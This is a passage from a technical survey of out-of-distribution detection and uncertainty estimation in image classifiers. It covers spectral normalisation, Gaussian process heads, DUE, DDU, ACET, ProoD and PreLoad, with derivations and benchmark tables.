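In this example, confidence falls mainly because the logit difference goes to zero. With a logit difference of 5, a variance of 1 alone would reduce confidence only from 0.993 to 0.986. The variance matters more if the Gaussian process has a larger overall scale. Liu and colleagues chose that scale using held-out familiar data and found that it had little effect on detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

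The distances in the table are between features rather than inputs, so if the extractor maps a photograph of a shoe to the features of a handwritten 3, the distance is zero and the confidence is 0.992.

### Variance that shrinks where there are no data

The random features make SNGP fast, but they also turn its head into a linear model with a fixed number of weights. Enough data can determine all these weights almost exactly, and the model's variance then becomes small everywhere. Similarly, fitting a straight line to a million points leaves almost no uncertainty in the slope and intercept, so the calculated uncertainty is small even far from the points, which is justified only if the true relation is a straight line.

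Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 on a curve-fitting task with no training data between $-3$ and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was large in this gap. With a million points from the same distribution, the uncertainty was as small in the gap as on the data. An exact Gaussian process would not behave this way. In the table above, replacing the 750 examples with a million would leave the variance at a distance of 3 at 0.9999. For endless streams of data, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the sum in step 4 with a moving average, which would also stop the matrix from growing, but van Amersfoort and colleagues did not test that version.

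Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), keeps the spectral normalisation and the residual connections but replaces the random features with inducing points, a small number of points in feature space that represent the whole training set. They start at the centres of clusters in the features of 1,000 random training examples, and training then adjusts their positions and values. The similarity function stays exact, so the variance rises away from the inducing points however much data there is. On the curve-fitting task, DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both sizes of training set. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, as using 1,000 changed the accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

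Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and found a fault in inducing points instead. In the gap and beyond both ends of the data, the predictions depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to zero. With random features, the predictions did return to zero, apart from some periodic ripples. They add that newer versions of the inducing-point method may not have this fault. On this evidence, random features are a poor choice for very large data sets, and anyone using inducing points needs to check where the points end up.

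### An objective that rewards collapse

Training a Gaussian process head together with the feature extractor can itself cause collapse, because the log determinant of the similarities in the objective rewards similar features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this reward has no upper limit when the network is unrestricted.

The objective has one term for how well the model fits the data and one for its complexity. Once training has found the best overall scale for the Gaussian process, the fit term equals $-N/2$ for $N$ examples, whatever the features are. The network can then improve the objective only through the complexity term. If it moves two examples ever closer together and the model assumes no noise in the data, the determinant of the covariance matrix goes to zero and the objective goes to infinity. In practice, the network's limited flexibility prevents this.

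The labels determine which examples the objective draws together. Take two examples with similarity $k$ and no noise. If both have the target value 1, the objective at the best scale is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12\ln\frac{1+k}{1-k}.$$

The objective rises from 0.55 at $k=0.5$ to 2.65 at $k=0.99$. If the targets are 1 and $-1$, it instead falls from $-0.55$ to $-2.65$. The best scale has to grow for the model to fit opposite values at nearly the same point, and this lowers the objective more than the smaller determinant raises it. The objective therefore rewards collapse within a class and penalises it between classes. Unfamiliar inputs do not appear in the objective, so it does not stop the network from moving them onto a class along with the familiar ones.

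### DDU: a density fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, avoid this objective by training an ordinary softmax classifier. Their method, DDU, keeps only the residual connections and the spectral normalisation. After training, a program passes the training data through the network once more and computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class. This gives one bell-shaped Gaussian density per class. For a new input with features $z$, the score is the weighted sum

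$$q(z)=\sum_y q(z\mid y)\,q(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar.

Unlike SNGP, DDU does not lower the softmax confidence, so a user who looks only at the confidence gets no warning that an input is far from the training data. For the linear classifier $f(x)=x$ used earlier, suppose the features of the two classes are normally distributed around 5 and $-5$ with a standard deviation of 1. At $x=20$, the softmax confidence is still 0.999999998, but the density is lower than at the centre of the nearer class by a factor of $e^{112.5}$, because the input is 15 standard deviations away.

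DDU's two separate numbers distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one. An ambiguous digit can have high density while the softmax splits the probability between classes. In DUQ, the same digit lies between two centroids and can be far from both, so DUQ may score it like an unfamiliar input.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this distinction with active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next. The pool contained 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the model chose by softmax entropy, its accuracy never exceeded about 50%, while DDU reached 70% with 240 labelled examples. Ambiguous digits have high entropy, so the entropy-based model kept choosing them, although their labels did little to improve it. They also show that one Gaussian per class generally cannot give both the best density and the best class probabilities, so they keep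 the softmax for predictions.

### Where the lower bound fails

The proof for residual blocks requires that $g$ have a Lipschitz constant below 1 and that every layer have as many outputs as inputs. The image networks used with SNGP, DUE and DDU do not meet these conditions.

The bound on the weights is usually too high to guarantee that distances are preserved. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work typically used bounds between 3 and 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 0.95 for small problems but 3 for CIFAR-10, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With $a=3$, the lower factor $1-a$ is negative, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The bound even allows $g(x)=-x$, which has a constant of only 1 and makes the block return zero for every input. If $g$ consists of two layers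 with a bound of 3 each, its constant can be as high as 9. Such values remain in use. For their benchmark in *probly*, a software library of uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it.

Batch normalisation raises the constant further. During training it subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. Its Lipschitz constant is

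$$\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_i}},$$

which is large if a channel varies little. SNGP normalises only the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues examined 15 ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found constants of up to about 12 in these layers, with 95% of the channels above 1. If a convolution with a bound of 0.9 feeds a batch normalisation layer with a constant of 12, the product bound is 10.8. DUE therefore limits the batch normalisation layers too. That gives the whole network a finite upper bound, but with a limit of 3 it still gives no lower one.

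In DUE's code, a convolution with a kernel larger than one pixel can exceed its chosen limit even after normalisation, because the code's estimate of the largest singular value can be too low.

### Fewer features than pixels

Lower bounds on the weights would not be enough, because the image networks also reduce the number of dimensions. DUE's network for CIFAR-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. Smith and colleagues use topology to prove that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space. A bi-Lipschitz map has a continuous inverse on its image, and no continuous map into fewer dimensions can have one.

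Counting points leads to the same conclusion. A square with sides of 100 units holds a grid of 10,201 points that are at least 1 unit apart. If a map turns each point into a single number and keeps these numbers at least $L_1$ apart, they span at least $10{,}200\,L_1$. But no two points in the square are more than 141.4 units apart, so the numbers span at most $141.4\,L_2$. Therefore $L_2$ is at least 72 times $L_1$. With a grid ten times as fine, it is at least 708 times $L_1$, and no fixed ratio is enough for every grid.

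For 3,072 pixel values and 640 features, take a ball of inputs with a radius $r$ times the spacing between points. The ball has room for at least $r^{3072}$ points. Their features have room for at most $(1+2rL_2/L_1)^{640}$, so

$$r^{4.8}\ \le\ 1+2r\,\frac{L_2}{L_1}.$$

For $r=10$, the ratio of $L_2$ to $L_1$ must be at least about 3,155, and it grows without limit as $r$ increases. The argument also holds for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because the set of such images contains a ball of radius 0.5.

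Van Amersfoort and colleagues list downsampling as the main limitation of DUE. Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aim to preserve it approximately.

### Distances along the data

The usual reply is that a classifier does not need to preserve every distance. Most points in the space of 3,072 pixel values are images of static that no camera would produce. Liu and colleagues define distance only between inputs on the data manifold, a curved surface of realistic inputs that may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For sentences, they mean distance in meaning, not spelling.

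The theorem about dimensions does not rule this out. Suppose a series of photographs shows the same scene as a lamp gets brighter. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, but one number can describe the lamp's brightness, and a map from photograph to brightness can preserve all distances within the series. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks roughly preserved distances after a large reduction in dimensions.

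However, the reply helps with unfamiliar inputs only if they also lie on the surface where the network preserves distances. If all training data lie on the line $x_2=0$, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ preserves every distance between them but still maps $(3,1000)$ to the same value as $(3,0)$. The surface has to include the house numbers as well as the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and nobody checks this during training because the training data contain no house numbers. The proof for residual blocks does not establish this either. The identity part of each block carries differences between pixel values, so the proof covers only pixel distance, and any other distance needs a separate argument.

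### Why coarse patterns may survive

Smith and colleagues explain more specifically which differences a convolutional residual network keeps. They use the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies).

They first split each downsampling layer into two parts, an ordinary convolution and the deletion of every second row and column. Together these give the same result as a convolution that moves two pixels at a time. Only the deletion reduces the number of dimensions, and its effect on frequencies is well understood. If a row of pixels reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, deleting every second pixel leaves 1, 1, 1, which is also what a plain white row would leave. Patterns that change slowly enough survive the deletion. Two downsampling layers of this kind preserve frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum,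 if a filter first removes the finer patterns so they don't appear as false coarse ones.

The residual blocks must also preserve coarse differences before each deletion. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and batch normalisation rescales all of a channel's frequencies together, apart from a shift in average brightness. Neither moves a difference from one frequency to another, but a ReLU does, because setting some pixels to zero spreads the difference over other frequencies. Suppose the low frequencies contain at least as much of the difference between two images as any other band of the same width. Spreading can then only weaken the low-frequency part. If $g$ also has a Lipschitz constant below 1, it cannot cancel the coarse difference that the identity part carries, and the block preserves at least a fixed fraction of it.

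The proof needs this assumption at every layer, not just for the input images. Smith and colleagues checked it on small residual networks trained on FashionMNIST. The assumption held for 86% of the inputs but for only 18% to 54% of the results inside the network. They then tested the conclusion directly by checking whether $g$ shrank the coarse difference between pairs of images:

| Bound on $g$ | Share of pairs that passed, at the worst of four blocks |
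|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 100% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 85% |
| No normalisation | 86% |

The conclusion therefore holds far more often than its proof guarantees, and results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. Networks with high bounds broke the condition more often early in training but mostly satisfied it by the end, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why. The last row also suggests that the architecture and ordinary training do much to satisfy the condition even without spectral normalisation. However, the test records only whether $g$ shrank the difference, not by how much. If $g$ leaves 99% of a coarse difference, the pair passes, but the block may preserve as little as 1% of it.

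Smith and colleagues also searched for collapse. Their program starts from a real image and takes many small random steps, removing from each step the part that would change the distance in feature space. The search succeeds when the image ends up far from where it started but its features have hardly moved. It succeeded on standard networks even when the program could change only coarse patterns. When the researchers inserted filters that removed fine patterns after every block, the program could no longer make coarse changes without moving the features, although it could still make fine ones. The filters greatly reduced accuracy.

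These results support a limited version of the claim. A residual network probably preserves large, coarse differences between ordinary photographs. It may not preserve the difference between the training data and an unfamiliar input that differs only in fine texture, or an image designed to deceive it.

### Setting both bounds directly

Another option is to design a network whose two bounds hold for the function as a whole, so that nobody has to multiply factors over many layers. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, do this with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They first build a network $F$ whose output is a convex function of its input and add $\lVert y\rVert^2/(2\beta)$ to make it curve upwards at a minimum rate. For an input $x$, the model then finds

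$$y(x)=\arg\max_y\ \bigl\{\langle y,x\rangle-F(y)\bigr\}$$

and returns $h(x)=y(x)+\alpha x$.

The upper bound follows from the curvature of $F$. At the maximum, the gradient of $F$ equals $x$. Because $F$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $1/\beta$, moving $y$ by one unit changes this gradient by at least $1/\beta$. So $y$ moves by at most $\beta$ when $x$ moves by one unit, and $h$ by at most $\alpha+\beta$. For the lower bound, convexity ensures that $y$ never moves against $x$, in the sense that $\langle y(x)-y(x'),\,x-x'\rangle\ge0$. The term $\alpha x$ therefore cannot cancel out, and

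$$\alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\ \le\ (\alpha+\beta)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

For example, take $F(y)=|y|+y^2/2$ with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Between $-1$ and $1$, the best $y$ is 0 and $h$ has a slope of 0.5. Outside this interval, $y$ increases with $x$ and the slope is 1.5, so $h$ reaches both bounds on its slope.

The upper bound is also easy to reach in training. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several networks on a function with a sudden jump, for which the best approximation is as steep as the limit allows. With a limit of 50, their model reached 99.9% of the permitted slope, compared with 32.5% for a network with spectral normalisation and 6.8% for BiLipNet, another 2024 design with guaranteed upper and lower bounds, which stacks several restricted layers. This comparison did not test how closely the models approach their lower bounds.

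To provide this guarantee, the model has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which Kinoshita and Toyoizumi estimate takes roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary network. The model stops the search after a finite number of steps. They prove an upper bound that holds after any number of steps, but the corresponding lower bound only in the limit. A single unit can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it can't represent even a quarter turn of the plane. Stacking units removes this restriction, but their bounds then multiply again. Another version applies the bounds to only some of the input variables, which makes it faster and more flexible but gives no guarantee for the rest. The theorem about dimensions applies to every version, so if there are fewer features than pixel values, the lower bound over the whole input space has to be zero.

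Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced DUQ's feature extractor with their network and removed the gradient penalty. On the two moons, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, the region of high certainty fitted the data more closely than DUQ's. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 against MNIST digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 against NotMNIST letters. But this network used $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=3$, so its guaranteed lower bound was zero, and the improvement is not evidence that a positive lower bound helps on images. The DUQ network in this comparison also scored well below the original, which reached 0.955 against MNIST in 2020. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet with DUQ but found no settings that made it competitive.

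Networks of this kind are not yet standard tools. The library by Hofman and colleagues includes SNGP, DDU and DUQ, and their paper lists DUE among the planned additions. BiLipNet and the network by Kinoshita and Toyoizumi are neither included in the library nor listed as planned.

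## Building low confidence into the output or the training

The methods described so far control how a network responds to changes in its input, which affects its confidence only indirectly. A more direct approach is to choose how confident the network should be away from the training data and impose that level regardless of the gradients. Researchers do this either by training the network to have low confidence on selected inputs or by changing the formula that produces the class probabilities.

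### Training on the most confident noise

Hein and colleagues concluded from their theorem on ReLU networks that only a change of architecture could remove high confidence arbitrarily far from the training data. For images, whose pixel values have a limited range, they proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each batch is images from the training set and half is noise. The noise starts as random pixel values or as training images with shuffled pixels. ACET then blurs both kinds and rescales them to the full range of brightness.

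Training on the noise images alone can leave pockets of high confidence between them. For every noise image $z$, ACET therefore takes 40 gradient steps towards the most confident image $u$ nearby, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and then lowers the confidence at $u$. The loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\ln p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k\ \ln p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

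The first term is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term is the logarithm of the highest confidence near the noise image. It is 0 when that confidence is 1 and, with ten classes, reaches its minimum of $-2.30$ when all classes are equally likely.

Hein and colleagues compared ACET with ordinary training and with a version that skips the search. These are the average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks:

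| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise without search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Most confident image near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Without the search, the network learned to give low confidence on noise but still gave almost complete confidence on images close to it. ACET removed nearly all of that confidence without reducing accuracy. It also raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. Neither method changed confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely than noise does, and AUROC for them stayed at about 0.85.

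The method suits bounded inputs because noise can cover the whole permitted range of pixel values. No distribution covers an unlimited space evenly, and an ACET network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. When Hein and colleagues repeated their scaled-noise test on ACET networks, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When they moved the scaled images back into the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network gave 3.4% of them a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% without ACET, but the share for the SVHN network was still 50.2%.

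Even within the permitted range, the training covers only the kinds of noise and change it includes. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) trained ACET on uniform noise, then searched differently shaped regions around noise images, which allowed larger changes in the directions in which the training images vary most. For 64.5% of the noise images with CIFAR-10 and 96.5% with CIFAR-100, the search found an image on which the network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on familiar test images. The rates were 0% and 3.5% for networks trained with a large collection of small web images as outliers.

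Using photographs as outliers in training did not make ACET reliable against other attacks. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used several attack methods to alter images of house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel. The AUROC of an ACET network trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.993 to 0.046, so almost every altered image received more confidence than a typical CIFAR-10 image.

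### Mixing the classifier with two densities

Meinke and Hein's own method puts the guarantee into the output formula. It combines the softmax probabilities $s_k(x)$ with a density $q_{\text{in}}$ for familiar inputs and a density $q_{\text{out}}$ for unfamiliar ones:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{s_k(x)\,q_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, set to 1 in the paper. The formula returns the softmax probabilities where $q_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $q_{\text{out}}$, and $1/K$ for every class where $q_{\text{out}}$ is much larger. The mixing never changes which class has the highest probability, so it does not affect accuracy.

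To bound the confidence, let $r=q_{\text{in}}/(\lambda q_{\text{out}})$. No softmax probability exceeds 1, so

$$p_k(x)\ \le\ \frac1K\cdot\frac{1+Kr}{1+r}\ \le\ \frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

With ten classes, the first bound is 0.55 at $r=1$ and 0.109 at $r=0.01$. If $r$ goes to zero, confidence approaches $1/K$ regardless of which network produced the softmax probabilities.

Meinke and Hein build each density from 100 Gaussian bumps. In the simplest case, each density is a single bump, and both have the same centre. If their heights are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and their widths $\sigma$ and $\theta$, then at a distance $D$ from the centre

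$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda\beta}\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2}\Bigl(\frac1{\sigma^2}-\frac1{\theta^2}\Bigr)\right).$$

This goes to zero only if $\theta>\sigma$, meaning that the density of unfamiliar inputs is wider than that of familiar ones. If it were narrower, $r$ would grow and the overconfident softmax would dominate the output far from the training data. The training program therefore keeps every $\theta$ at least twice as large as the largest $\sigma$.

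With several bumps, let $D$ be the distance to the closest familiar bump, counted in widths, and let $c$ be the distance from its centre to that of an unfamiliar bump. By the triangle inequality, the input is at most $D+c$ from the unfamiliar bump. Inserting this into the ratio gives a quadratic inequality in $D$, and solving it shows that no class probability exceeds $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ once

$$D\ \ge\ c\left(\frac2\Delta+\frac1{\sqrt\Delta}\right)+\theta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\ln\frac{(K-1)\,A}{\varepsilon\lambda\beta}},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1,$$

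where $A$ is the total height of the familiar bumps. To express this as a distance from the training data, one adds the distance between the nearest training point and the centre of the familiar bump. The published formula omits the 2 under the root, so it gives too short a distance, but the limit of $1/K$ is unaffected.

The required distance depends only weakly on $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, which appear inside the logarithm. The number of dimensions matters much more, because in $n$ dimensions a bump twice as wide has to be $2^n$ times lower to keep the same total probability. With ten classes, one bump for each density at the same centre, $\sigma=1$, $\theta=2$ and $\lambda=1$, an input in one dimension has to be 3.7 units from the centre for confidence to fall to 0.11. The distance rises to 75.4 units in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

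In 3,072 dimensions, the formula works almost like a switch: the ratio $r$ falls from 100 to 0.01 between 75.3 and 75.4 units from the centre of the familiar bump. Typical samples from the bump lie about 55 units from its centre, so they keep their softmax confidence, as they should, but an unfamiliar photograph at 55 or even 70 units also keeps its confidence.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the confidence everywhere within a distance $R$ of an image, calculated as if every familiar bump were $R$ closer and every unfamiliar bump $R$ farther away. Around each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest region in which this bound is at most 0.11 for their CIFAR-10 model. They then searched the same regions for images on which other models were confident. In every region, they found an image to which a network trained with Outlier Exposure gave more confidence than to the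 median CIFAR-10 test image. A small drawback is that their own model also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11.

The densities did not help on ordinary unfamiliar photographs. Outlier Exposure and the density method used the same collection of web images as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC against house numbers was 0.988 with Outlier Exposure and 0.982 with the densities, and against CIFAR-100 it was 0.953 and 0.942. The densities were better only on uniform noise, where they scored 1.000 and Outlier Exposure scored 0.988. Meinke and colleagues later dropped the density method from their comparisons because it has no advantage over Outlier Exposure unless the inputs are very far from the familiar data.

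### Guarantees close to outliers as well

Their successor, ProoD, replaces the two densities with a second network that estimates the probability $p_{\text{in}}$ that an input is familiar:

$$p_k(x)=s_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{1-p_{\text{in}}(x)}{K}.$$

With ten classes, confidence is at most $0.9\,p_{\text{in}}+0.1$, so an upper limit on $p_{\text{in}}$ limits confidence even if an attacker has complete control over the softmax. The second network is small enough for a program to compute such a limit. The program starts with the permitted range of each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) had already applied this calculation to whole classifiers, but those classifiers had to be shallow and were less accurate.

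The guarantee for unlimited distances comes from a separate requirement that all weights in the second network's last layer be negative. The features entering this layer come from ReLU units, so they are never negative. Far enough along a ray, each feature is an affine function of distance, so it must either stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, the negative weights drive the score towards minus infinity, $p_{\text{in}}$ goes to zero and confidence goes to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues found a growing feature in every case they checked.

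On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate, against 94.91% for Outlier Exposure, and its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from unaltered house numbers was 0.983. If an attacker may change every pixel of the house numbers by up to 0.01, ProoD's AUROC provably stays at 0.533 or above, while Outlier Exposure's fell to zero. These guarantees are valid but still too weak for a user who expects attacks, because 0.533 is barely better than chance and the guaranteed value for CIFAR-100 was only 0.197.

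### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues add a class for "none of these" to the softmax. An ordinary extra class does not solve the problem at large distances, because its logit also grows in proportion to distance and wins only in directions where it is the steepest. In their method, PreLoad, the extra logit depends on the squares of the features:

$$z_{K+1}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,h_j(x)^2+b,\qquad w_j>0.$$

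Their first theorem applies to any feature extractor and states that confidence in a familiar class cannot approach 1 as an input moves away along a ray. They prove it by contradiction, but a direct calculation also gives the limit. If class $c$ has weights $v_j$ and offset $b_c$, its lead over the extra class is

$$z_c-z_{K+1}=\sum_j\bigl(v_jh_j-w_jh_j^2\bigr)+b_c-b\ \le\ \sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{4w_j}+b_c-b,$$

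because each bracket is a downward parabola in $h_j$ with its peak at $v_j^2/(4w_j)$. The lead therefore has a ceiling that holds for every input.

The ceiling on confidence can be close to 1. Suppose that the only feature is the input $x$, the logits of classes A and B are $2x$ and $-2x$, and the extra logit is $0.1x^2$. The probability of A peaks at about 0.99995 near $x=10$, where A's logit is 10 higher than the extra logit. The two logits are equal at $x=20$, and the extra logit is 30 higher at $x=30$.

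The second theorem is stronger but applies only to ReLU networks. Far enough along a ray, the familiar logits grow at most linearly with distance, while the extra logit grows quadratically, so the probability of "none of these" approaches 1 in almost every direction. The proof requires at least one feature to keep growing. If the feature in the example stopped at 10, as in the clipped ramp, A would keep its probability of 0.99995 at any distance, and the first theorem would still hold but would not be useful. When the second theorem does apply, the highest softmax probability far away is again close to 1, but it belongs to the extra class, so users have to treat that answer as a refusal.

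Rashid and colleagues tested the methods on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on more ordinary inputs. These are FPR95 values, the shares of OOD inputs accepted as familiar, for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Scaled noise | Average of six OOD sets | CIFAR-100 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 100% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
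| DDU | 0% | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 27.3% |

The six sets are four image collections and two kinds of noise with pixel values in the permitted range. The 20% figure for the ordinary extra class has an error bar of 20 points, which one complete failure in five runs would produce.

The squared features help in the first column, but in the other two PreLoad does no better than the ordinary extra class. Both methods used the same 300,000 miscellaneous images as outliers in training, so the outliers explain the good results on ordinary images better than the theorem does. The outliers did not help with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, where PreLoad accepted 80.5% of the unfamiliar images and an ordinary softmax accepted 79.2%.

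### Why a distance-based head depends on the features

DDU's perfect score on scaled noise raises the question of whether a density or distance in feature space gives the same guarantee without any outliers. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on modeling how single cells respond to interventions, includes a relevant theorem for ReLU feature extractors. In the last linear region along a ray, the features are $Vx+a$. If the rows of $V$ are linearly independent and the density is suitably smooth, the density at the features goes to zero as $x$ moves outward in almost every direction.

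The condition applies to the feature extractor, and the output head cannot enforce it. If the only feature is the clipped ramp, which violates the condition, the feature has the same value at $x=5$ and $x=5{,}000$. Any head that takes only the features as input, including those of DUQ and SNGP, therefore returns the same confidence at both points.

Even when the condition holds, an input far from the training data can have as high a density as a training point. For example, an extractor that keeps only $x_1$ satisfies the condition, so the density eventually falls as the input $(3,1000)$ is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. But $(3,1000)$ itself has the same density as the training point $(3,0)$, because both have $x_1=3$.

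Meinke and Hein avoid the problem by measuring distance between pixel values, so their guarantee doesn't depend on a feature extractor. However, the Gaussians they fit to those values describe images too crudely to separate one kind of photograph from another. Features can separate photographs better, but how well depends on the extractor.

### What researchers have carried on

Recent work on images has mostly continued the training approach. *RODEO* (2025) generates outliers and trains a detector on attacked versions of them, which significantly improved detection under attack. It argues that useful outliers must be varied, close to the familiar data and clearly different from it in content. ACET's noise differs in content but is not close to the familiar data, which is consistent with ACET's lack of effect on CIFAR-100. *HALO* (2025) argues that training should also include attacks on familiar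 images. It shows that the usual adversarial training of classifiers does not protect outlier detection, using a two-dimensional example with two familiar classes and two groups of outliers.

The extra class also remains in use. *FodFoM* (2024) trains one on artificial outliers and reports the best results on all its benchmarks. Dividing the highest probability among the familiar classes by that of the extra class improved its score further.

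*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a standard ImageNet classifier that was highly confident about many pictures of striped textures. Every detection method that used the classifier's logits failed on those pictures. None of the guarantees for unlimited distances addresses this failure, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and the pictures have ordinary pixel values.

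Such theorems matter more when an input really can keep growing, as time does in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026). The paper's model treats its last-layer weights as uncertain, which provably makes long-term predictions less overconfident than fixed weights would. The researchers trained it on patients' visits from 2005 to 2008 and tested it on visits by some of the same patients from 2016 onwards. Long-term predictions improved substantially, although the later test data contained only 103 observations.

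Uncertain weights do not bring confidence all the way down, however. With two classes and a ReLU extractor, the average logit difference at a large distance $t$ is about $mt$ and its variance about $vt^2$. In the formula that SNGP uses, the distance cancels, and the probability settles at

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $m=1$ and $v=0.25$, confidence levels off at 0.96, compared with 1 for fixed weights and 0.5 for a model that is completely unsure.

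## Do the gains come from preserved distances?

Networks with spectral normalisation or a two-sided gradient penalty often detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better than ordinary networks. The usual explanation is that these constraints keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones in feature space, so the output head can separate them. But the constraints also regularise the network, which can make it more accurate, and researchers have usually introduced them together with a new output head or architecture. Any of these changes could raise the AUROC for OOD detection even if distances were no better preserved.

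### Early evidence from SNGP and DUE

SNGP adds spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process head to an ordinary residual network. In 2020, Liu and colleagues also tested each addition alone. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD data, the results were:

| Network | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.882 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.879 |
| Gaussian process head only | 0.876 |
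| Both (SNGP) | 0.923 |

Neither addition helped alone, but together they raised AUPR by 0.041. This is the expected result if preserved distances caused the gain. An ordinary head does not respond to distance, so preserving distance in the features helps it little, and a Gaussian process head cannot use distances that the feature extractor has destroyed.

Spectral normalisation could also produce this pattern by limiting how much the extractor stretches distances. The head's similarity falls so fast with distance that it is only 0.000004 for features 5 units apart. If an unconstrained extractor stretches distances a great deal, even two familiar inputs have a similarity near zero. Under this explanation, the gain would come from the upper bound on distances and would have nothing to do with feature collapse.

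On CIFAR-10, by contrast, either addition alone greatly improved detection. But normalisation alone raised the calibration error on corrupted images from 0.153 to 0.178. Preserved distances don't easily explain why normalisation improved detection in a network with an ordinary head. All four networks had residual connections, so the comparison cannot show how much these contributed.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported larger gains for DUE in 2021. With DUE's constraints, the two earlier Gaussian process networks improved their AUROCs for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, one from 0.498 to 0.959 and the other from 0.876 to 0.958. But the networks also differed in architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

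### Do stronger constraints help more?

If preserved distances improve uncertainty, a stronger constraint should improve it further, at least up to a point. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this and also compared the methods on a harder task than OOD detection. They corrupted photographs in 15 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, and measured whether a network was more uncertain about its wrong answers than about its right ones. The AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one:

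| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| Dropout, averaged over several passes | 0.866 | 0.818 |

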